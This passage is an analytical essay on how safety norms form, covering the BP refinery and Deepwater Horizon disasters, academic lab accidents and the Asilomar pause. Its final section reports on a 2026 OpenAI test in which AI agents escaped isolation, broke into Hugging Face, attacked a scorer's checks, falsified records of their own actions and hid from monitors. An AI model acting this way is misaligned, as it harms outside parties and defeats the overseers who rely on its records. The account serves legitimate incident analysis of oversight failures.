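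Process safety was worse than those rates suggested. BP's system did not ensure that refineries kept up with the company's own standards for inspecting equipment, maintaining critical alarms and shutdown devices, or investigating near misses. The panel found that people at every refinery tolerated serious departures from safe practice. Plant managers changed jobs too often to lead on process safety, and headquarters had overloaded staff with well-meant initiatives.

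The panel praised the refinery at Cherry Point, in Washington State, for its "very positive, open, and trusting environment". It found no such trust at Texas City and two other refineries, though Texas City was improving. But it found significant weaknesses in process safety culture at all five refineries, including Cherry Point. The openness Ely and Meyerson admired isn't enough to control these hazards, because people also need to know what to look for and have the resources to fix what they find.

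BP had told the panel not to assign blame or determine the cause of the explosion, so the panel's report can't prove that false confidence led to the deaths. The Chemical Safety Board's investigation, also published in 2007, comes closer to showing this. It found that the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that the tower had held too much liquid during most previous startups. These were useful warnings, but injury rates leave out releases that hurt nobody.

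### The visit to Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the crew of Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling company Transocean, was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. To check that the cement at the bottom was keeping oil and gas out, the crew ran a "negative pressure test", which involves lowering the pressure inside the well and watching for anything pushing its way in. The readings suggested a leak, but the crew decided that the cement had held. According to the Chemical Safety Board, there was no written procedure for the test or standard for passing it. The crew then replaced the heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater. Oil and gas rose to the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

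Four senior managers were aboard, two from BP and two from Transocean. BP executive Doug Suttles later confirmed that they had come partly because of the rig's "outstanding record" (Fleming 2010). The rig had gone nearly seven years without what he called a significant safety accident. The visitors had arrived about seven hours before the blowout, according to the sociologist Andrew Hopkins. All four had worked as drilling engineers or rig managers. Hopkins argues in *Management Walk-Arounds* that if they had paid attention to the well, they would almost certainly have seen that it was flowing and stopped the work. That is probably too confident, since an experienced crew had misread the same signs. But the visitors had come to promote safety and paid almost no attention to the most dangerous job on the rig.

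For years, BP and Transocean had focused on personal safety rather than blowouts. In 2004 Transocean assessed the rig's major hazards and made 27 recommendations, almost all about personal safety and none about blowouts. A document meant to reconcile the two companies' safety rules covered six topics, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection, but not loss of well control. The federal regulator had given the companies 15 safety awards, using criteria that focused on personal safety.

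They also had warnings about wells. In December 2009 the crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, was slow to notice oil and gas entering a well. Some reached the rig floor but did not catch fire, and the emergency valves closed in time. Transocean wrote up the lessons but did not effectively pass them to crews outside the North Sea. A little over a month before the disaster, Deepwater Horizon's own crew was slow to respond to a smaller inflow. BP investigated and discussed it with Transocean, but this seems to have changed nothing.

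### Why injury counts miss explosions

Transocean's main measure was its total recordable incident rate, which uses a standard formula:

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked.

The rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time workers put in each year. It includes any injury that needs more than first aid, and a death counts the same as a cut that needs stitches. In a company with 20,000 full-time workers, 11 deaths would raise the rate by only 0.055.

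Transocean's rate for 2010 was 0.74, better than the 0.85 recorded by October 2009. In its annual filing the company claimed an "exemplary statistical safety record" despite the deaths, according to ENR's *Executives of Firm in Gulf Oil Spill Get ‘Safety’ Bonuses* (2011). The bonus formula set the safety portion's payout at 115%, but a board committee cut it to 67.4% because of the deaths. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the dead, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) recounts.

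The hope that minor injuries can indicate the risk of major ones goes back at least to Herbert Heinrich, an insurance company's safety expert, who estimated in 1931 that every major injury came with 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. The inference is reasonable when minor and major injuries have the same cause. A worker who slips on an oily floor may bruise a hip or break his neck, and cleaning the floor prevents both. But clean floors and safety glasses don't stop a tower from overfilling. An explosion usually requires several barriers to fail, such as a gauge, an alarm and a relief system, and the people who decide whether those get repaired may never go near the equipment.

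The two kinds of accident also happen at very different rates. A refinery might have 50 minor injuries a year and a 1-in-200 yearly chance of an explosion. If its managers halve the injuries, they will see the improvement within a year. If they let the equipment decay until the yearly chance of an explosion is 1 in 50, four times what it was, they still have a 90% chance of going five years without one, so they may not notice for years that the risk has grown.

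The remedy is to count smaller failures of the barriers, which happen often enough to show a trend. After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (the industry's trade body) and the steelworkers' union to write a standard for counting them. The institute published one for refineries and petrochemical plants in April 2010, the month of the Macondo blowout.

| Tier | What a company counts | Example |
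|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the worst consequences | A fire that kills someone |
| 2 | Lesser releases | A small leak that hurts nobody |
| 3 | Times a safety system had to act | A pressure relief valve opening |
| 4 | The condition of barriers and procedures | Inspections done on time |

The lower tiers give more data and earlier warning. On a drilling rig, a company could count inflows into the well and time the crew's responses. These measures concern the well itself, though no set of measures guarantees safety, as a witness told the board at a 2012 hearing.

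### What companies praise and punish

A company can collect plenty of safety reports and learn little from them. Transocean required everyone on Deepwater Horizon to fill in a card every day describing something safe or unsafe. The cards recorded visible lapses, such as missing safety glasses, but workers could not see a bad cement job thousands of feet below them. Workers told investigators that the quota produced pointless cards and that safety meetings dwelt on how many cards people had written. Some held back because they had seen colleagues lose their jobs over a card. By contrast, on the platforms Ely and Meyerson studied, a worker who admitted a costly mistake was admitted to the Millionaire Club.

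Steven Newman, Transocean's president, saw part of the problem. In September 2009 he wrote to his managers that their supposedly predictive measures were "all just different incident metrics" and did nothing to prevent accidents. He proposed asking each rig's manager how many jobs had gone ahead without a planning discussion. The manager would obviously say zero at first, and Newman would then ask how the manager knew, which the manager could answer well only by going out on deck and watching.

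The bonus plan did not follow his reasoning. Financial results determined 70% of executives' bonuses and safety 20%, and the safety part depended on injuries, the potential severity of incidents, and heavy objects that fell. Zohar's experiments suggest this matters because workers put more effort into whatever their bosses keep asking about, and at BP and Transocean the bosses kept asking about injuries.

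The same method can be applied to explosion hazards. At the refinery Zohar and Luria studied, observers tracked, among other behaviors, whether workers prevented fires by grounding electrical equipment and using tools that don't make sparks. The managers who flew to Deepwater Horizon could have asked to see the results of the pressure test and praised anyone who doubted them. To do this, a company has to decide in advance which accidents could destroy the whole site, then reward people for reporting suspected faults in the barriers against those accidents, even when the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

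Shell's 84% figure is also based on accidents, probably mostly everyday ones, so it can't show whether the company's platforms became less likely to blow out. The habits behind it could well have helped prevent blowouts, though. According to Ely, workers learned to say things like "I'm not sure how to read this meter".

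## University laboratories: chemistry after deaths, genetic engineering before any accident

A university has much less say over its laboratories than an oil company has over its platforms, where it can change whom it promotes. A professor who wins grants chooses the experiments, recruits the students and largely decides how carefully they work. American chemists worked this way until a fatal fire in 2008 and an explosion in 2010 pushed their universities to make changes. Molecular biologists had much the same freedom in 1974, when they stopped some of their own experiments before the work had hurt anyone.

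### The fire at UCLA

Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji was a 23-year-old research assistant in Patrick Harran's chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). On 29 December 2008, during the winter break, she was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites on contact with air, when the plunger came out. Her synthetic sweater caught fire. She was not wearing a lab coat, and the fire burned 43% of her body, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire*. She died 18 days later.

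*A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) finds causes at every level of the university. Harran knew that Sangji had little experience working independently, but said he had not trained her to handle this kind of chemical. A postdoctoral researcher who may have given her some general advice did not follow the manufacturer's instructions and did not think he had ever read them. UCLA's safety officers knew that researchers often skipped protective gear, but had no power to penalize them.

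Two months before the fire, university inspectors found people in Harran's laboratory working without lab coats, and nobody had fixed the problem by the time of the fire. A week before the fire, an experiment in another UCLA laboratory cut and burned a graduate student's face and neck, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New details emerge in fatal UCLA lab fire*.

UCLA described Sangji as an experienced chemist who had completed the training. Investigators at Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, found that she was neither experienced nor well trained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report faults professor, UCLA in death of lab assistant* (2012). The agency fined the university $31,875. A Cal/OSHA investigator recommended charging Harran and UCLA with involuntary manslaughter, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Tragic lab accident kills young worker* (2012).

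In December 2011, prosecutors charged Harran and the regents, who govern the university, with felony violations of the labor code. It was thought to be the first US criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory (Los Angeles Times, 2018). The regents got their charges dropped in 2012 by accepting responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, promising new safety measures and endowing a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name (Los Angeles Times, *UC regents strike plea deal in UCLA chemistry lab death*, 2012).

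In his own 2014 deal, Harran agreed to do 800 hours of community service and teach chemistry in the summers, and he acknowledged in court that he was "ultimately responsible" for his staff's safety. Sangji's family had wanted a trial or a plea, according to NBC Los Angeles' *UCLA Professor Charged in Fatal Lab Fire Settles to Avoid Prosecution*. A judge dismissed the charges in September 2018, nine months early and over the prosecutors' objections, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*. The case frightened many professors, but it never reached trial, so no jury decided whether leaving a novice untrained was a crime.

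### Ten grams at Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010 a fifth-year graduate student at Texas Tech University was stirring an explosive when it went off. He lost three fingers and injured an eye. His research group was making potential new explosives for a program, funded by the Department of Homeland Security, that studied how to detect them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* explains why he was handling so much of the material.

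The two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams. They told some of the students and assumed those students would tell the newer ones. None of the students investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts," which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

Testing used up much of a compound, and batches could differ, so the injured student and a first-year student he was mentoring decided to make enough for all the tests at once. That was about 10 grams, or 100 times the limit. They did not ask the professors, and no written rule required them to. They had found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet with water or a solvent, and assumed that a larger amount would not either. The injured student wore goggles while he broke up the clumps with a mortar and pestle. He then took the goggles off and walked away, but came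 back to stir the compound "one more time."

The same research groups had a near miss with an oversized batch about three years earlier, when a student mixed up units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. A professor found out at a group meeting and immediately split it into smaller portions. The student who later lost his fingers saw this happen, but nobody told anyone outside the groups or wrote down a rule. In another incident, a reaction started banging and the student running it fled. The group concluded that she should have stayed to inform the emergency responders.

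Texas Tech's inspectors often found violations in the chemistry laboratories, but they couldn't shut a laboratory down. They worked for the facilities office, which had no authority over professors. Some professors thought inspectors who reported violations to the department chair were "building a case" against them. Others said they could not "babysit" their students.

The law was little help. Texas had not extended workplace safety rules to employees of public universities, so Texas Tech had written its chemical safety plan voluntarily. It modeled the plan on a federal standard for poisons and carcinogens, which does not require anyone to assess the danger of an explosion. BP had made a similar mistake at its refineries by tracking injuries as a measure of explosion risk.

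### Why chemists' norms stayed weak

The Chemical Safety Board compared Texas Tech's professors to lords of "fiefdoms", who formally answer to a superior but mostly do as they like on their own territory. Even the department chair, whom people often consider responsible for safety, usually runs a laboratory too and has to keep working with the other professors after a dispute over safety.

Students also leave every few years. Turnover alone need not be harmful, since the Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers thought it kept crews training. But the navy trains every new sailor, while most of Texas Tech's chemistry graduate students had never taken the university's safety class. The department had kept no attendance records for the class since 2002. For most of these students, the main safety instruction was a 1991 video meant for undergraduates, who do experiments that someone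 else has already made safe.

Professors get grants, tenure and prizes for results, and Ménard and Trant knew of none who had lost a job or funding over a poor safety record. Some supervisors still admire students who work alone at all hours. In a 2010 survey by the American Chemical Society, about 70% of faculty and 52% of graduate students said they worked alone in the laboratory at least occasionally. Los Alamos had forbidden working alone on hazardous experiments in 1945.

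Chemistry also has an old tradition of treating injury as a sign of dedication. In the 1840s the German chemist Justus von Liebig told a new student, August Kekulé, that nobody got anywhere in chemistry without ruining his health. But modern researchers mostly name time, hassle and apathy as the barriers to safety. Nobody at UCLA or Texas Tech seems to have gone without protection to impress anyone, and production pressure and ignorance explain both accidents better than prestige does.

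Finally, chemists have no shared record of what goes wrong. In the studies Ménard and Trant reviewed, between 25% and 38% of laboratory workers had been in an accident they did not report to their supervisor. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes a university where several researchers had fires with the same reagent, lithium aluminum hydride, and none of them reported a near miss, so each could think of their fire as a private mishap. Small-scale work makes this worse, because some universities may never have a serious accident and so feel little need to review their practices, as AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* points out.

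### What chemists say they do

The best-known comparison of workplaces is a 2016 survey by Imke Schröder and colleagues. It covered 991 people in university laboratories, 133 in government and 120 in industry, according to *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories*.

| Share of researchers who say they do this | University | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
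| Consistently wear a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wear eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |
| Assess the risk before an experiment | 18% | 36% | 43% |

About 70% of the university researchers had received safety training, but only 26% got it within 30 days of starting experiments. Yet more than 90% of the researchers thought their laboratory was a safe place to work. Ménard and Trant conclude that risky habits are so normal in academia that insiders no longer notice them. That is plausible, but the researchers might also be partly right, since most of them will never have a serious accident. Ménard and Trant complain that nobody has compared attitudes with accident counts. The survey answers are also self-reported, and people tend to exaggerate how often they wear goggles.

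Newer work has not shown that training helps much. Zhao et al. (2024) surveyed chemistry students, about 20% of whom had been injured in a laboratory. Neither the amount of training nor the frequency of safety discussions was related to how often accidents happened. But *국내 연구실 사고 발생 기관의 특성 분석*, an analysis of South Korean records from 2018 to 2020, found that institutions with accidents had lower completion rates for safety courses. Both results are correlations, and the Korean one may only reflect that well-run institutions are better at both training people and avoiding accidents.

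Students in the 2024 survey who had been hurt, or had seen a near miss, chose safer options when they read about hypothetical dangers. This seems to contradict the experiments in which people who learned of a lucky escape took bigger risks. The results may differ because some near misses look like successes, as when a rover comes through a dust storm, and others look like failures, as when a flask bursts beside a classmate without injuring anyone.

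### Are universities eleven times as dangerous?

In 2013, executives from the chemical companies Dow, DuPont and Corning wrote to the magazine Chemical & Engineering News that researchers were 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. They credited the figure to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *A very good point by Jyllian Kemsley* (Chemjobber, 2013), a chemist's blog post, reprints the claim with a rebuttal by Kemsley, an editor at the magazine.

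Kemsley had asked the companies for their data. They had divided the injury rate for everyone at American universities, including cooks and groundskeepers, by the rate for everyone at Dow, so the figure can't be used to compare their laboratories. Kemsley (2016) adds in *Source of the OSHA statement* that no reputable public statistics on research laboratories exist.

Dow was also an unusually safe company. In the message *Source of the OSHA statement*, Backus (2016), the head of safety at Washington University in St. Louis, notes that by the same method the laboratories of DuPont and Corning would be three to five times as dangerous as "industrial" ones. At his own university, laboratories had a much lower injury rate than the campus as a whole. But the letter's lead author replied, fairly, that most universities leave students out of their injury counts.

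An older claim, that academic laboratories have 10 to 100 times as many accidents, came from James Kaufman, who ran a safety institute and based the figure largely on his surveys of a few chemistry departments in the 1980s. Corrections have had little effect. *Implementation of Chemical Health, Safety, and Environmental Risk Assessment in Laboratories*, published years after Kemsley's rebuttal, still attributes the "11 times" figure to an OSHA survey.

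South Korea has better data because its law requires universities, companies and research institutes to report laboratory accidents. The requirement covers injuries that need more than three days of treatment, according to *Analysis of accidents in chemistry/chemical engineering laboratories in Korea* (Kim, Jo and Roh, 2024). Universities had 146 of the 232 accidents in 2019, or 63%, according to Kim's *80% of Laboratory Accidents Occur at Universities*, and students were 67% of the people the law covered. That is about 1.7 university accidents per 10,000 students and 2.0 accidents elsewhere per 10,000 other people, some of whom were university staff.

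The year before looks worse for universities, which had 308 of 379 accidents, about twice the rate of everyone else if the population was similar. However, *Fire Safety Knowledge of Firefighting Equipment among Local and Foreign University Students* reports 87 university accidents out of 140 for the same year. From 2019 to August 2024, universities had 59% of 1,711 accidents, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Increasing Laboratory Safety Accidents... "Criteria for Major Accidents Should Be Expanded"*.

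None of these figures is close to 11 to 1. But they don't show that universities are as safe as companies, because many students spend only a few hours a week in a laboratory. Nobody seems to have counted those hours, but if the average student spent a third as long there as other researchers, the 2019 rate per hour would be about two and a half times that of the other researchers.

### Biologists stop before an accident

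The contract that paid for explosives research at Texas Tech required a committee to approve any work with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different organisms, before it began. Making explosives required no approval, although chemists had been losing fingers and eyes to them for two centuries. No known laboratory accident with recombinant DNA had killed anyone, but biologists themselves had asked for rules for this work in the 1970s.

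In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher teaching there, was alarmed and telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed at first, but he consulted other colleagues, could not rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment. Pollack objected seriously and months ahead, unlike Raemer Schreiber at Los Alamos, who had made his objection to Louis Slotin as a joke minutes before the accident.

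By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to join DNA and copy it in bacteria, and other laboratories wanted to try it. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, into bacteria that could multiply it. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause.

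About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the moratorium. They argued for three days. Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, now thought restrictions were pointless because nobody could measure the risk. Then several lawyers spoke, and one explained that an infected technician could sue a scientist and the university for a lot of money. The organizers wrote a statement overnight, and a large majority approved it the next day.

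### Matching the barriers to the risk

The Asilomar statement allowed most experiments to go ahead behind barriers, with stricter barriers for experiments estimated to be more dangerous. Some barriers were physical, such as filtered cabinets, and others were biological. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, had urged scientists at the meeting to use bacteria too weak to survive if they escaped.

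The NIH turned this into detailed rules in June 1976, with four grades of laboratory, from P1 to P4. The agency assumed that DNA from animals more closely related to humans was more likely to carry something that could infect people.

| Source of the DNA going into *E. coli* | Minimum laboratory | Minimum host bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with it | P1, an ordinary laboratory | The standard laboratory strain |
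| Mice and most other mammals | P3, with restricted access and air drawn inward | A weakened strain |
| Adult monkeys or humans | P4, with airlocks and sealed cabinets | A weakened strain |

A scientist could also use human DNA in a P3 laboratory if the strain had passed further tests. A strain qualified as weakened only if no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the added DNA going outside the laboratory, or at most about ten in a spill of a billion. The rules banned some experiments outright, such as cloning genes for the deadliest toxins.

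The weakened bacterial strain protects people even when they are careless, whereas goggles work only if people wear them every time, which is why the U.S. Chemical Safety Board ranks protective gear among the least reliable controls. Biologists had a rare chance to build the safeguard into the dangerous material itself, though many found the first approved strain miserable to work with because it grew so poorly.

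The NIH began to relax the rules within three years. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, since it could barely survive in the human gut. Government scientists then exposed mice in a P4 laboratory to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s the NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments.

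This relaxation looks a little like NASA's growing comfort with damaged O-rings, but the NIH had tested its fears directly instead of relying only on a run of safe outcomes. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that the evidence was narrow and that scientists and companies eager to get on with the work did much to bring the relaxation about. She may be right, but laboratories have since done a huge number of these experiments under looser rules without any known outbreak, so the first estimates of risk were probably too high for ordinary work.

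### Why they stopped without a death

Biologists did have some deaths in mind. In 1973 an assistant caught smallpox in a London laboratory, and the disease spread outside and killed two people. Many researchers had also caught diseases from the germs they studied. None of these cases involved recombinant DNA, but they made it easy to imagine an escape.

It also helped that in 1974 only a few laboratories could do the work, and many of the people who ran them knew one another. When other scientists asked Cohen for his plasmid, the small ring of DNA that made the method practical, he had them promise not to pass it on or use it for certain dangerous experiments. Chemists could not have restricted tert-butyllithium this way, because anyone with a university account can order it from a catalog.

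Government agencies paid for most of the research, so they could enforce a rule by threatening to withdraw funding. Nobody's income depended on the method yet, since Genentech, the first company built on it, didn't open until 1976. A seven-month pause did each scientist little harm as long as rivals paused too, so it was a milder version of the hockey players' helmet problem.

Scientists also feared, with reason, that outsiders would write the rules if they did not. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of ordinary residents studied the subject for months before the city let the work resume under extra conditions. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills over the next two years, but none passed. Because guidelines already existed, scientists had a strong argument that no law was needed.

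The call to pause came from people who had a lot to lose by waiting. Berg had shelved his own experiment, so it was hard to dismiss him as an envious rival or a bureaucrat. Some of the most respected biologists made caution respectable themselves, whereas on the oil platforms the company had to change what earned respect.

### Who was missing at Asilomar

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff mocked the scientists at the meeting as arsonists forming their own fire brigade. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. That was a little unfair, since reporters had attended. The activist group Science for the People wanted technicians, students and cleaners to have a say, because they would be the first to get infected.

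The organizers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Berg defended this for decades, saying they had only a few days and would otherwise have agreed on nothing. He was probably right, but the omission was serious. A Soviet delegation attended the conference while its government was secretly setting up a program to engineer germs for war, and rules meant to prevent accidents could not stop people from making germs dangerous on purpose.

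Around 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. The organizers invited ethicists, security specialists and social scientists as well as biologists. This time the main themes included biological weapons, artificial intelligence in biology, and organisms designed for release, which physical containment can't address.

People saw mirror life as the closest modern parallel to the 1974 pause. Living things build their proteins from molecules of one handedness, and a bacterium made from the mirror images might evade the defenses of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working toward such cells, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make one. As in 1974, no accident had happened, and some of those asking for restraint were giving up their own project. But they wanted a ban with no obvious end date, whereas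 Berg's group had wanted a pause only until scientists could agree on safeguards.

### What each kind of norm needs

Attention to safety after a death fades as the people who remember it leave, unless it leads to lasting changes in practice. After Sangji died, the University of California inspected laboratories more often, tightened procedures for dangerous chemicals and required more training. Professors had long said that such measures would slow research, and Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023) tested this in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, using data on 592 of the university's chemistry laboratories. They compared laboratories that handle chemicals with those that only do theory or computing, before and after 2008. Publications from the laboratories that handle chemicals fell by about 3% relative to the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Laboratories that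 had relied most on dangerous compounds afterwards used fewer flammable and unfamiliar ones.

The study measured papers and chemicals rather than injuries, so it can't show that the new rules made anyone safer, but it does weaken the main excuse for not having them. Other universities were free to ignore the lesson, and the National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014) describes students and faculty who move from a school with little oversight to a strict one and are surprised by the difference.

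Professors respond more reliably to funding conditions than to advice. After the Texas Tech explosion, Homeland Security made its grants conditional on safety plans and independent review, and the universities in the program stopped their explosives work for four to ten months. When the Texas Tech group started again, its professors set a written limit of 50 milligrams, half the earlier verbal limit and a tenth of what the review board would have allowed. Under a broader South Korean plan from April 2026, laboratory heads face fines if they neglect protective gear or risk analysis and a serious accident follows, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Expands Safety Management Personnel and Strengthens Accountability*. Students in high-risk laboratories will need four hours of training before they start, up from two.

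Safety norms are harder to set before an accident, because people have to be convinced of the danger without a death to cite as evidence. Asilomar succeeded with a small group of scientists, a hazard they could describe precisely, a short pause, and a way to loosen the rules as evidence came in. In 2008, Berg doubted that it could happen again in the same way. He wrote that most of the scientists in the 1970s had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, but that many now worked for companies. Company employment is also an obstacle to calls to pace AI development.

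Good intentions did not stop some researchers from breaking the rules on genetic engineering. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it. The team later destroyed the results and started over. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at UCLA, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval. Neither patient is known to have been harmed, but Cline had to resign as head of his division, and the NIH took away some of his grants.

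## OpenAI's 2026 test escape: the warnings and the decisions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and the company didn't learn of the intrusion until a week after it ended. But in May some of its staff had seen agents getting around their restrictions, and OpenAI had halted and restarted the tests only days before the break-in.

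### Why some safeguards were off

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack flawed software. OpenAI (2026) explained when it first disclosed the incident that it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking by its public models, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. This is sensible, since a model that refuses to try gets a low score, which shows little about what criminals could do with it if they got past the filters.

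OpenAI had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors were not running on the tests in question. Monitoring a model's reasoning doesn't lower its score, so OpenAI could have run the monitors and still measured maximum ability.

Without filters or monitors, OpenAI relied mostly on isolation to contain the agents. They had no direct internet connection and weren't supposed to communicate with one another, though they could install software through a shared internal service. Any sign that they were getting around the isolation therefore suggested that the main remaining barrier was failing.

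People had also chosen the model and the tasks. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, carried out most of the intrusion. The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators thought some of those might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and when they had no legitimate way to finish a task, they looked for ways to cheat.

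### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report, which it published on 26 August, gives most of what outsiders know about the human decisions.

| 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access | No halt on record |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
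| 4–5 July | The service crashed, and responders found that it had been seriously compromised | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board | Tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nothing about the intrusion at Hugging Face, which was at its peak | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
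| 19–21 July | A new alert led to files containing Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st |

OpenAI has not said who was on the team that saw the first signs in May, whom they told, or whether they had the authority to stop the run. Two days after the sighting, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its safety practices fitted new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents, but someone who sees an agent leaving notes for other agents may not think of it as a critical incident. OpenAI later conceded that such behavior didn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

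The on-call staff made the most consequential decision on 27 June, when they let the run continue despite having a fairly good diagnosis. They knew which test was responsible, that its agents were communicating, and that the agents were using the software service to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons. One possible reason is that signs of hacking are easy to dismiss during a hacking test, when the agents are supposed to be attacking something, though only what the test has given them. Agents had also gained administrator control of the service on 26 June, but responders didn't learn this until the service crashed the following week.

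The crash was a near miss that forced people to examine the problem again. Responders handled it as a security breach. They closed the route the agents had used and told the software's developer about the flaw, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. This was competent work on the fault they had found, but it didn't address why agents that were supposed to be separate had started working together. The team in May and the responders of 27 June had both identified the message board, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't know that it existed or why it mattered. The tests resumed after two days, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

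Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' continuing attacks on OpenAI's own research systems, where they had gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. If the agents had stopped when Hugging Face shut them out, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn that they were responsible for the intrusion.

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". The blog post is more accurate, because at least the June responders had enough information to justify a halt.

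### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

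OpenAI had first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. According to the investigators, however, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they believed the scorer would check whether they had got their answers legitimately. Much of the attack was therefore an attempt to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

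The agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that they had succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. Such falsification can undermine any safety system that relies on those records, much as forged logs undermined the navy's checks aboard USS Hampton.

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events in May and the later attacks on its own systems. OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation from the review. The review therefore covers the agents' actions in detail but barely addresses why people let the tests continue. Nobody outside OpenAI has published an account of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July comparable to the presidential commission's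 report on Challenger.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators wrote that this had affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, but that they stood by their findings. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, criticized this dependence. He wanted dozens of properly independent people with as much time and access as they needed.

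The exact prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents was also omitted, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues did establish that the agents were allowed only one method of attack and were told they would fail if they used another. The agents had therefore been told the limits of the task, if not every boundary around it.

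### The incident OpenAI did not mention

Ten days after publishing its report, OpenAI had to acknowledge another case. Its agents had spent about two months using a nearly dormant German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits and swapping advice on cheating and hiding from human monitors. Outside researchers uncovered the activity, and Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had known about it for weeks. According to Nolan, unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than denying that its executives had.

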